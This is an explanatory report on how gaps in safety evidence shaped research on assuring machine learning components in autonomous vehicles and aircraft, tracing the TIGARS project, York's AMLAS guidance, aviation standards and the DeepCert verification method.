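# How gaps in safety evidence shaped research on machine learning in autonomous vehicles and aviation

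## Safety cases and the evidence machine learning leaves missing

A machine learning (ML) component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on example data. In cars and aircraft, ML components do tasks that engineers struggle to program by hand, such as spotting pedestrians in a camera image or debris on a runway. Before a developer uses one where a failure could kill somebody, a regulator or a customer will want to know why it is safe enough. In many industries, developers answer with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require one.

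People who write safety cases for ML components repeatedly encounter evidence gaps, which are claims the safety case needs but for which there is no adequate evidence, or no method of producing it. Since the late 2010s, a university, a standards organisation, an aviation regulator and a defence research agency have each tried to set out what the missing evidence should look like, or paid people to produce it.

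### A stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, derive safety requirements for a detector that finds stop signs in video from a driverless car. Before considering the neural network, they ask how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles when judged against a careful and competent human driver, how many signs it will meet in that distance, and how far away it must detect one to stop without braking hard. The answers lead to three requirements. The detector must correctly find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must stay below 1% in each frame. The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

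How safe these numbers are depends heavily on the rest of the car. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames a second captures roughly 180 frames of the sign, and the detector is allowed to miss it in nine of them. At the same frame rate, the limit on false reports would allow a phantom stop sign every three or four seconds. Neither error rate is alarming if the decision software waits for several detections to agree before it acts, but the same detector could be dangerous with different decision software.

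The network outputs labelled boxes on an image, so the engineers have to restate the requirements in terms of those boxes. Paterson and colleagues ask for a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the network finds more real signs, reports fewer false ones and places its boxes more accurately. The network has to maintain this score in rain, fog and glare, and when damage or an obstruction hides part of the sign.

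The safety case then has one claim at the top and smaller claims below it, each with something a reviewer can inspect.

| Claim | Evidence under it |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the detector meets its safety requirements in the stated environment | The claims below, taken together |
| A score of 0.90 captures what the three requirements were for | Expert review, simulation, and a calculation that converts box errors in pixels into metres on the road |
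| The training and test images suit the job | Records of collection and labelling; counts of images for each sign and weather condition |
| The developers built the network soundly | A log of design decisions; results on the team's internal test images |
| The network meets the requirement on images that played no part in its development | Tests on a separate set of images, weighted towards hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog; mathematical proofs where the engineers can get them |
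| The network still performs once it runs in the car | Repeat tests on the car's own computer; monitoring in service |

Gathering evidence for one claim tends to create work for another. In the York example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive on British roads, so the team has to check for signs that Britain does not use and remove them. The set also has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Someone then has to argue that synthetic rain degrades the network's output as real rain would.

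### Why ordinary software evidence does not carry over

Engineers already have well-tried ways to show that software is fit for safety-critical use. For aircraft, the main standard is DO-178C, which US and European aviation authorities accept. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes its central idea, traceability, which requires a developer to link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check that code, and the results of those tests. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code to confirm that the code meets every requirement, and from code to requirements to confirm that the program contains nothing that wasn't required.

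The standard also requires developers to measure test coverage. They write tests from the requirements, run them and measure which parts of the code ran. If a branch never ran, either a test is missing or the branch does something unintended. This works well for hand-written software because its branches determine what it does. For example, a branch might run only if the speed is above a set value and the landing gear is down.

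The code of a neural network is a short, repetitive sequence of multiplications and additions, and everything specific to stop signs is in numerical weights that a training algorithm set automatically. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that nobody can practically trace those weights to particular functions, so the traceability objectives can't be met. The developer can achieve full coverage, but it is little evidence of safety because almost any input runs all of the code. A developer could report 100% coverage for the stop-sign detector after testing it on a single photograph. The same paper cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen test reached 100%. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo,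 Airbus and Collins Aerospace, makes the same point about coverage.

How much this matters depends on what the software does. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for a network to comply at Level D, the second-lowest level. They treat the trained network as "low-level requirements", a layer of detailed design that developers do not have to trace or verify at Level D. The reasoning is sound, but it does not make the network any better understood. The approach works because the standard demands less at Level D, and it does not work at the levels that cover the most dangerous failures.

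Cars have a similar problem under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) assessed the 75 software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition. Of these, 34 concern individual software units, and about 40% of the 34 did not apply to an ML component. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) gives code inspection and structural coverage as examples of requirements that do not carry over. The 40% figure may overstate the problem, because one of the inapplicable techniques is a rule against using a variable name for two purposes, which a neural network does not need. Salay and colleagues suggest rewriting such rules around their intent, which would make some of them applicable to ML.

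Salay and colleagues also found a problem that is harder to work around. ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify a component's behaviour completely and then check each stage of the design against the specification, but a training set is a collection of examples and is always incomplete. For perception tasks, a full specification may be impossible in principle, because nobody can write down the exact rules that make a patch of pixels a pedestrian. Partial rules, such as Salay and colleagues' "less than 9 feet tall", catch some errors. But a team that could write complete rules for recognising a stop sign behind a branch at dusk would have much less reason to use machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between what people intend a component to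 do and what the written requirements capture.

In 2021, a joint aviation committee of SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a formal gap analysis, usually called the Statement of Concerns. SAE International issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, and EUROCAE issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*, numbered ER-022. The committee reviewed existing standards to determine how and why developers could not rely on them for ML. The review was groundwork for a future means of compliance, which is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a requirement has been met. According to AIN (2021), an aviation news outlet, the document also proposes a staged plan for writing the new standard.

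Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns. Besides traceability and specification, these include whether the training data is sufficient, how to detect unintended behaviour, whether designers and users can interpret what the system does, and how to connect a component with a statistical error rate to conventional systems built on deterministic assumptions. Both EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the US Federal Aviation Administration endorsed the concerns. The document was a fairly coarse guide for researchers. Dmitriev and colleagues, who did their own objective-by-objective analysis, observe that it discusses possible remedies without going into the standards' specific objectives.

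### Three kinds of gap

Lists like this one put very different problems side by side. The reason evidence is missing matters to anyone deciding what research to fund.

Sometimes no method exists for producing the evidence a safety case needs. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) built an assurance case for a generic autonomous vehicle to find its gaps. One was in formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. They warn that vision components "may be intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. To prove that the stop-sign detector finds every stop sign, for example, someone would first have to define, in pixels, the set of all images that contain one, and that specification is missing. Bloomfield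 and colleagues are more hopeful about components that plan the vehicle's movements, where engineers can in principle state the relevant properties. If they are right about vision, more research may never close this gap, and the sensible response is to design the vehicle so that its safety does not depend on the detector finding every stop sign.

In other cases a method exists but does not scale. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular image will not change a network's output, a property known as local robustness. Paterson and colleagues report that these proofs require a lot of computation and do not yet work for networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. The inputs are also large, since a single high-definition video frame contains about 6.2 million numbers. The obstacle is fairly well defined, and faster algorithms or smaller networks would help.

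The remaining kind of gap appears when the method works but nobody has agreed what result is good enough. A team can measure the detector's mean average precision, but that doesn't establish whether 0.90 is safe, and the figure comes from a worked example rather than a regulator. The 95% requirement has the same weakness. If the team pools equal numbers of frames from twenty signs, a detector that caught every frame of nineteen signs and none of the twentieth would score 95%, and the car would drive straight through the twentieth junction. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds among the questions that remain open. More mathematical work would do little to settle them, because setting these thresholds takes accident data, committee time and somebody with the authority to decide.

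One claim can have more than one of these problems. In the York example, the engineers use tests and proofs to determine how well the detector performs as fog thickens. In an illustrative plot, its score drops below 0.90 once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the tool's own scale. A better proof technique would locate that point more reliably and for larger networks. To complete the safety case, someone would still have to show that fog on real roads stays below 0.5, or decide how often it may exceed that level.

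### The four efforts

Four efforts recur in the history of these gaps. Three produced guidance or a standard describing what a developer should argue and show. The fourth, a research program, funded new tools.

Hawkins and colleagues at York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme published the AMLAS guidance in February 2021. It gives developers a six-stage process and reusable argument templates for building the safety case of a single ML component.

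UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, requires a safety case for the whole product and uses driverless road vehicles as its main example. UL, a US safety standards organisation, developed it with Philip Koopman of Edge Case Research and published it in April 2020.

EASA issued its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021 and a second, wider one in March 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the regulator's guidance documents set out the objectives it expects applicants to meet, including "learning assurance", its name for the activities that give confidence in how developers handled an ML component's data and training.

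In August 2017, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the Assured Autonomy research program (DARPA, 2017). According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, the program's goal was technology for "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally assure a system at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that assurance as the system operates and changes.

Some of the research was under way before the best-known lists of gaps existed. DARPA announced its program three and a half years before AMLAS appeared and nearly four years before the Statement of Concerns. Did the gaps these efforts exposed later direct verification and testing research, or were researchers already working on those problems for their own reasons? Where research did follow, how long did it take to yield usable evidence, meaning evidence that a standard, a regulator or a deployment decision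 relies on?

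## How to tell whether a gap led to research, and whether the result is usable

A published gap directed research if it caused researchers to do something they would otherwise have skipped or done later. Nobody can observe what they would otherwise have done, so the judgement has to rest on dates, documents and some guesswork about motives. Four checks, done in this order, usually get as far as the record allows:

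1. Find the dated text that names the gap. It has to be specific enough that somebody could try to close the gap and fail. "AI is hard to verify" gives a researcher nothing to do, but "no tool can check Python code for safety-critical use" might lead someone to build one.
2. Find later work that cites the text, or that a funder paid for in order to close the gap. A contract that repeats the gap's wording is stronger evidence than a citation, because it cost somebody money.
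3. Check whether the same work was already under way. The authors' earlier papers often reveal this, as do the oldest entries in their reference lists.
4. Ask what else could explain the work. A new technique may have made an old problem tractable, an accident may have frightened an industry, or a company may have needed the result to sell a product.

Treating every later citation of a gap as evidence of influence would overstate how much research the gap led to. Researchers often open verification papers by citing a standard or a list of open problems to show why their work matters, and they may have added the reference after finishing the work. A useful test is whether the method would change if the citation were removed. If the researchers took their test case or pass mark from the cited document, it probably did influence them.

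Listing old research under a new heading causes a similar mistake. When a regulator publishes objectives, research organisations have good reason to match their existing projects to those objectives, as NASA did with EASA's. The regulator learns what already exists, but the resulting table looks like a table of research that the objectives prompted. The quickest way to tell the difference is to check when the projects started.

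Funders also tend to evaluate their own programs, using much material from the people they paid. The dates and technical results they report are usually reliable, but both groups want more funding, so their descriptions of impact deserve less weight than evidence that an outsider used the result without being paid to.

### A scale for usability

Research can respond directly to a gap and still produce nothing usable in a safety case. The scale below measures how far a method has progressed toward use in a safety case, regardless of what prompted it. The examples use the stop-sign detector and a hypothetical proof that it tolerates a certain amount of fog.

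| Step | What somebody has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown the method on a toy problem | Researchers complete the proof for a tiny network that sorts small pictures of signs |
| 2 | Shown it on a realistic component | They complete it for a full-size detector that could run in the car |
| 3 | Written it into guidance or a standard as acceptable | A standards committee accepts such a proof as support for a stated claim |
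| 4 | Relied on it in an approval or deployment | A regulator or manufacturer allows the car on the road partly because of the proof |

A method provides usable evidence only at steps 3 and 4. If a document only suggests that developers consider a method, the method has not reached step 3. Some methods will skip that step, since a company can rely on evidence that no standard mentions. A method that was tried on a realistic component but didn't work has not reached step 2.

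The score rates a method for a particular claim. Static analysis, the checking of source code without running it, is at step 4 for claims about hand-written code because engineers have used it on safety-critical software for decades. It provides no evidence about whether a network recognises pedestrians.

To compare delays between cases, a researcher needs to record when the gap became public, when a funder committed money, and when the method reached each step. They should also record the earliest work on the same method, because it may predate the gap. Publication dates are safest, since internal dates vary. If a method has not reached a step, they should record when someone last checked. Counting only the methods that reached the step would make the average delay look too short.

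### TIGARS

Bloomfield and colleagues found gaps using an assurance case for a generic autonomous vehicle, which came from a project called TIGARS. The same team named the gaps, tried to close them and reported the results, so readers can easily find the links between the gaps and the research, and may overrate them.

Adelard, a London consultancy that works on safety-critical systems, led the project. Its partners were City, University of London, and three Japanese organisations: Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the company Witz. The University of York's programme on assuring autonomy paid for part of the project. Bloomfield and colleagues name the UK Department for Transport as the other funder, while Adelard's *TIGARS* page names the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a UK government body. Neither source gives an amount.

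Kelly (2018), in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, listed an Adelard-led project on road vehicles among the first five that York had agreed to support. The main dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Other researchers publish the earliest neural network proof method that the TIGARS team later reviewed |
| September 2018 | York is finalising contracts for its first five projects |
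| May 2019 | The team completes a report on gaps and challenges |
| September 2019 | A journal article describes the gaps in public |
| February 2020 | The team issues its final technical notes |
| August 2020 | Adelard completes the first version of its safety case templates for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory |
| February 2021 | Adelard completes the final version of the templates |

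*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, a 2019 journal article by Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, outlined a safety case for an experimental vehicle. They worked down from claims about the whole vehicle to claims about its ML components, and up from what existing techniques could prove or measure. A gap was a place where those techniques could not support the claims.

Their article concentrated on gaps in three areas. Developers often build a trial vehicle before deciding what it will be for, so they cannot say how trustworthy its parts need to be. A vehicle meant for a city's transport system needs much more scrutiny than one that will only run on a test track. In security, most ML systems came from designers who had not considered attacks systematically. In verification, the available proofs addressed a property of doubtful relevance, and there were no static analysis tools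 for Python, the language of many ML libraries. The article also left open whether defence in depth, which layers protections so that no single failure causes harm, was feasible for ML-based systems.

### What the team tried

Bloomfield and colleagues assessed other people's formal verification methods but did not prove anything about their own vehicle. Most of the methods dealt with local robustness to small changes in an image, and the team could not find a claim in its safety case that such a proof would support. Engineers can only prove local robustness around images they already have, and the vehicle will encounter others. The permitted size of the change is arbitrary, since the mathematical distance between two images is a poor guide to whether people see a difference. An attacker could also cover up a stop sign instead of making small changes to the image.

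They concluded that research on this property was not a priority for real-time critical systems, which seems a little too strong. York's later stop-sign example applies proofs to thickening fog, a change that cars do encounter, although the problem of unseen images remains. The most scalable method the team reviewed had handled a network with six layers and hundreds of neurons, so for vision systems these proofs were at step 1.

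The team had more success with static analysis. They ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool that many developers of high-integrity software already used, on the source code of YOLO, an open-source object detector. An early prototype of the project's test vehicle used YOLO to help control its speed. The tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many places where the program released memory without checking that it was valid to do so. This last fault could cause the program to load network weights that were wrong but looked plausible. In some demonstration code, two processes could use the same stored image at once, which in a vehicle might cause the detector to miss an object.

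This reaches step 2, because the code came from a working prototype. But it supports only a narrow claim. Bug-free code can still run a network that fails to detect pedestrians, and the team had not yet traced any of the bugs to a wrong detection. The tool works on C and C++. For Python, the team found only simple checkers, and it recommended that someone develop better tools or that companies rewrite safety-critical code in another language.

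The simulation work used a modified Yamaha golf cart, which the team intended as a taxi on private land. It carried a stereo camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Bloomfield and colleagues tested its control system in a fully virtual environment, then put the real cart on rollers in a laboratory.

The virtual environment ran slower than real time. It processed about 57 seconds of driving in each minute, so at that rate it would be half a minute behind after ten minutes. The timing also varied between runs, so nobody could repeat a test exactly. If the cart behaved differently after a software change, the change might not be the reason.

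In the laboratory, the team placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart. YOLO often classified the whole panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, and mistook some other equipment for a fridge. The cart also had a problem that had not shown up in the virtual tests. After a braking command, it had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, so one false reading was enough to halt it.

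These discoveries about the cart were useful, but they did little for its safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that even when a test gave the expected result, they were unsure whether they could trust it. The method did not reach step 2, even though it was applied to a realistic component.

For defence in depth, the team could draw on experiments on conventional software from the 1980s onwards. These had shown that two independently written programs typically fail together ten to a hundred times less often than one program fails alone. The gain is smaller than it would be if the failures were unrelated, because different programmers find the same problems hard.

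The golf cart measured distance with a camera and a lidar, so there was no majority when the two disagreed. The designers relied on the lidar and used the camera as a check. On a small radio-controlled car, the team tried a network that classified the track ahead as straight or curved and then switched the steering to one of two specialist networks. In offline tests, this did significantly better than a single network, although the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist.

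The team trained a neural network to recognise attacks in records of computer network traffic, which were unrelated to vehicles, and then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test records rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 records that it had got right before retraining. The team called these errors "regression faults". Judging from the rounded accuracy figures, retraining must also have corrected about 3,000 earlier errors.

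On average that is a clear improvement, but it could still be dangerous in a vehicle. A camera network may detect obstacles that the lidar misses. If retraining removes that ability, both sensors will miss those obstacles even though the camera's average score has gone up. The team had not tested for this on a vehicle, so its evidence on defence in depth was at step 1. Future teams can now check for regression faults too.

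### Did the gaps direct the work?

There is some direct evidence that gaps led to research within the project. In the final notes, Bloomfield and colleagues reproduce part of a table from the May 2019 gaps report that lists each gap beside the project's response. One gap is how defence in depth could reduce the trust needed in an ML component, and the response is to study defence in depth in ML components and in the design of the whole system. The experiments on the radio-controlled car and the traffic records fit that description, although the choice of traffic records probably depended more on what data was available than on the gap.

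The static analysis is harder to attribute to the published gaps. The September 2019 article that published the gaps already contained the YOLO results. The reference list in the final notes shows that the team visited Polyspace's web page in March 2019, two months before the date on the gaps report. According to the University of York's *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS)*, the project began with a workshop at which the team identified gaps in the vehicle and developed approaches to static analysis. The most likely explanation is that the team's existing skills shaped both the list of gaps and the response to it.

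York's list of TIGARS publications also includes a January 2019 article on open systems dependability, an approach to keeping systems trustworthy as they change. Its title refers to the link between research under CREST, a Japanese funding programme, and an international standard from 2018. York was still finalising the TIGARS contract in September 2018, so most of this work almost certainly came before the project, and counting it as a response to the project's gaps would mislabel it.

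Commercial need is another possible explanation. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a way of writing safety cases that Adelard had promoted since the 1990s and a security code of practice it developed in 2018. By the final notes, Adelard had trained 50 engineers in an updated version of its safety case method and had 200 more on a waiting list. The recommendations may well be right, but Adelard had reasons to make them whatever the gap analysis found.

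TIGARS seems to have had a modest influence. The gaps it listed led people to apply existing methods to ML components, and investigating its question about defence in depth revealed a phenomenon worth studying. There is little sign that the list started a new line of verification research.

### From TIGARS to the Dstl templates

Dstl commissioned the 135-page set of safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for autonomous systems with ML components. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, run-time monitors, ML-based sensors and changes to the system over time. A developer adapts the relevant structure of claims to a particular system.

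The treatment of run-time monitors, which watch a component in operation and trigger a safe fallback, is the easiest part to trace. Bloomfield and colleagues had described three kinds in the TIGARS notes. An environment monitor checks for conditions the network handles badly, such as poor weather. A health monitor checks for unusual activity inside the network, and a behaviour monitor checks whether the network's outputs break a set rule. The 2021 templates contain the same three kinds under the name "guards". Their figure on whether a monitor is feasible also has the same title as one in the TIGARS notes.

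The later report develops the idea using "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false or its support inadequate. A developer has to answer each one or change the safety case. The team held two workshops with UK defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany to improve the templates.

The templates almost certainly drew on the TIGARS material, since all four editors of the TIGARS notes were among the templates' five authors. This overlap also explains why the first version was ready only about five months after the final TIGARS notes, as the authors did not have to interest another research group. The templates are weaker evidence that the gaps influenced anyone else, although Dstl did choose to pay for the work. Dstl had its own reason to want it, because the templates had to suit UK regulations and some defence requirements.

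The basic monitor design is older than both projects. Bloomfield and colleagues had adapted it from a 2017 ASTM International standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The design had therefore reached step 3 in aviation before TIGARS began, and in this case a standard shaped the research.

The templates do not take the ML version to step 3. They are offered as a basis for discussion and feedback, and Dstl's sponsorship is not a decision to accept any particular evidence. A developer who uses a template must also still show that the monitor works. The TIGARS golf cart had a monitor that used the lidar to brake for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed the obstacle or misjudged its distance. Even after the team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart braked much later than it should have, and the team had not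 found out why.

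## How York turned a list of barriers into AMLAS

TIGARS was one of 26 demonstrator projects in the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. These projects worked on the safety of autonomous systems in particular settings, such as roads, hospitals and factories. According to York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme ran from 2018 to 2023 on £12 million from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Split evenly among the demonstrators, that would be about £460,000 each, but the programme also ran its own research and trained more than 1,000 people, so the typical grant was probably much smaller.

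If gaps in safety evidence shape research, the effect should be likely to show up at York, because the same organisation listed the gaps and chose which projects to fund.

### The 14 barriers

The programme began in January 2018, and by July it had a list of 14 "critical barriers to assurance and regulation". The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* defines a critical barrier as a problem that must be solved for a particular system or domain to avoid outcomes such as a safe system going unused, an unsafe one entering service, or accidents causing a backlash.

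The list covers robots and autonomous systems of every kind, and several of the barriers are mainly about people. One is how a human operator can regain enough awareness of a situation to take over control safely. Another is what information investigators will need after an accident. Three barriers bear most directly on evidence for ML components:

- **Training and testing AI:** how to show that training and test sets cover enough of the environment to justify controlled use of the system.
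- **Verification:** how to find effective ways of verifying AI components, and whether any useful measure exists of how much of a model's learned decision-making the checks have covered.
- **Adaptation:** how to assure that a system stays safe if it changes its behaviour in operation, for example by learning, and what regulation would allow people to accept the risk.

York comments that when a barrier has no solution, regulators sometimes withhold approval. At other times they approve the system anyway, because they have no grounds for rejecting it without an agreed way to assess it. A developer whose system is approved this way has little commercial reason to pay for research, so a serious gap could go unfunded for years without delaying any products.

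The programme used the barriers to focus its calls for demonstrator projects. These calls offered funding, so they are better evidence of influence than a citation. But the barriers are so broad that applicants could have fitted many existing plans to them. For example, almost any project on checking neural networks would count as a response to the verification barrier, and it is hard to say what result would remove that barrier.

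The timing also makes it less likely that the list shaped the earliest projects. York was already finalising contracts for the first five in September 2018, two months after it listed the barriers, and the applicants had probably planned much of their work by then. The list could have had more influence on later calls.

### What the Body of Knowledge contains

The demonstrators contributed their results to the Body of Knowledge, a free online collection of guidance on assuring and regulating autonomous systems. York wrote an introduction to it in June 2018, a month before the list of barriers, and completed the full structure in July 2019. The first practical guidance went online on 8 April 2020. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020) describes 67 areas in four sections: defining what a system should do, implementing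 it, controlling deviations from it, and gaining approval. York staff, programme fellows and the demonstrator teams wrote the guidance.

The index of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge* links to guidance under 27 headings, though there may be more guidance that it doesn't link to. Fifteen of those headings are in the section on implementation and four are in the section on deviations. The index lists eight pieces of guidance on interactions between people and machines, from fields that include social care and aviation. It lists three on verifying a learned model, two of them from the automotive projects TIGARS and Safe-SCAD.

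Several entries that matter a great deal for ML have only "To be determined" in the space for practical guidance. One is the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations*, which covers how a component that met its requirements in development might still go wrong in service. In that entry, the programme says such deviations are often harder to find in ML than in traditional systems because learned models are hard to explain. The entry on what to do about them, *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements*, has no guidance either.

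The programme divides an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding and deciding. It published guidance on deviations in sensing, such as a poor camera image, but its entries for the other two, *3.1.2 Identifying understanding deviations* and *3.1.3 Identifying deciding deviations*, are blank. Guidance was therefore missing for understanding, the step where ML is used most, such as when a network judges from an image that a pedestrian is present. Both blank entries now carry the name of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the £10 million partnership that succeeded the programme, so they were still empty after the programme ended.

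An entry may be blank even though relevant research exists. People may have published work without turning it into guidance, and York's own staff may have put their effort into AMLAS, which came out ten months after the first entries. Either way, a blank entry gives no help to a developer working on a safety case.

### From a survey to six stages

AMLAS draws heavily on a survey from May 2019, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). The survey reviewed methods for assuring ML at each stage from collecting data to running a model in service. Ashmore worked at Dstl, the defence laboratory that later commissioned Adelard's templates. Calinescu and Paterson, who worked at York, then helped write AMLAS, which follows the lifecycle in their survey. According to Paterson and colleagues, the survey also supplied the four properties that AMLAS requires of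 data.

The AMLAS guidance has 17 activities in six stages. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a component that detects pedestrians at a crossing.

1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the ML component has to meet. In the example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct positions. The requirement can be less demanding if a conventional component provides a backup.
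2. **Requirements.** The engineers restate this in terms that apply to a model. Every box that the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
3. **Data.** The team writes requirements for the data and then gathers separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their design choices, and select from the candidates that pass the internal tests. They may have to trade missed objects against false alarms.
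5. **Verification.** The team checks the selected model on data that played no part in development. It also uses mathematical proofs where it can.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model into the system and test whether it still meets the safety requirements there.

If any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the model misses pedestrians in heavy rain, the team may need to add more images of rain or rethink the requirement.

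Each stage ends with the team filling in an argument pattern, a reusable diagram whose boxes hold the claims, assumptions and evidence. The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, which many industries already use for safety cases. Curly brackets mark where a developer must insert details of a particular system.

AMLAS covers only the ML component. Its first pattern includes the explicit assumption that other engineers have correctly identified the component's safety requirements. If those engineers have overlooked a hazard, a team could complete all 17 activities properly and still have an unsafe component.

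### How an empty box exposes missing evidence

The verification pattern is the most useful of the six for finding gaps. Its top claim is that the model satisfies a particular safety requirement, and separate arguments from testing and formal verification support that claim. Paterson and colleagues apply the pattern to their stop-sign detector, with fog as the difficult condition. The table lists the pattern's main boxes and what their example provides for each.

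| What the pattern requires | What the fog example provides |
|---|---|
| Verification was independent of development | A separate set of verification images |
| The model passed its tests | Scores on those images |
| The test images can check what the requirement was meant to achieve | Extreme conditions and hard combinations, chosen with domain experts |
| The test platform resembles the one in the car | No specific evidence |
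| The properties chosen for proof capture the intent of the requirement | An assumption that the right labels in fog are what matters |
| The model has those properties | Proofs for the images in the verification set |
| The mathematical model resembles the real network and its environment | No comparison between simulated fog and real fog |

Suppose a developer has proved that the detector can handle a certain amount of simulated fog. The proof belongs in the second-to-last row. Even if it is flawless, the developer still needs evidence in the last row that the simulation resembles fog on a road. If nobody has compared the two, that box stays empty, and the developer can mark the claim with the notation's symbol for one that still needs support. A reviewer could spot the gap without understanding the proof. A researcher would also have a fairly clear task, which is to photograph signs in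 measured amounts of real fog and check whether the network responds as it does to the simulation.

This is much more specific than the 2018 verification barrier. Someone could try to fill the box and fail, so a safety case built on the pattern can expose a gap that passes the first check for influence on research.

The pattern can miss gaps. Several claims use "sufficient" or "sufficiently representative" without setting a threshold, so a team could fill a box with a weak argument and make the diagram look complete. The formal verification argument also covers only "any formal verification undertaken", so a team that attempts no proofs can leave out that whole side of the diagram, including the empty boxes that would have shown the gap.

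### Training and test data

The 2018 barrier was how to show that data covered the environment well enough. Ten months later, Ashmore and colleagues proposed splitting this question into four properties. Data should be relevant, representing the place and equipment in which the model will operate. It should be accurate, with errors in collection and labelling kept within limits. It should also be balanced, with enough samples of each kind of object, and complete, with samples of all the conditions in the requirements.

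AMLAS turned these four properties into claims in its data pattern in February 2021, two years and seven months after the list of barriers. The link between the barrier and the guidance is fairly convincing here because the programme employed the people who did the work. However, the survey drew on a large existing literature about managing data, so most of its material would have existed without York's list.

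In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues name six features that the images should vary in: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. The first three features have four settings each and the others have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The team must collect samples of every viable combination, and equal numbers of samples for each sign in the British highway code. If there were 100 kinds of sign and every combination were viable, the team would need 172,800 images to have one of each sign in each combination. One of each would still be too few, because two images of a damaged sign in fog can look very different.

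Real data sets are much less tidy. In the example, images of some wildlife warning signs are scarce, so the team merges those signs into one class. This balances the class counts but adds no images of wildlife signs, and the network no longer learns to tell the merged signs apart. That is probably harmless for a detector whose main job is to find stop signs. It would matter more if the merged signs required different responses from the car.

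AMLAS sets out what developers should argue about their data but leaves them to justify how much data is enough. In 2025, seven years after the York programme listed this barrier, Paterson and colleagues still considered the safety justification for data requirements an open question.

### Verification and DeepCert

The programme's guidance on verification, the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario, from tests or from analysis of the learned algorithm. Test data must be separate from training data and cover the scenarios well. York acknowledges that any usable model has to make assumptions about the environment, and that these are difficult to specify and check.

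A method called DeepCert addresses part of that difficulty. In 2019, the TIGARS team had objected that the available proofs addressed a property of doubtful relevance. Paterson and colleagues write that measures of local robustness can lose the meaning that matters for safety, and that DeepCert and other work arose to address this. This is the clearest case in the York material of a gap in safety arguments changing what verification researchers tried to prove. However, the account comes from York, and researchers were proving properties of neural networks years before the programme began.

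To use DeepCert for fog, an engineer first writes a function *f*(*x*, *e*) that adds fog of level *e* to an image *x*. Joining this function to the network *h* gives a single function, *h*(*f*(*x*, *e*)), that takes a clear image and a fog level and returns a label. For each image in the verification set, the engineer then tries to prove that the label is correct for every fog level below a limit, ε. The network cannot misclassify any of those images at fog levels below the largest ε for which all the proofs succeed.

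Testing could sample only some fog levels, whereas the proof covers all of them up to the limit. This is an advantage if a network does well at two fog levels but fails at one between them.

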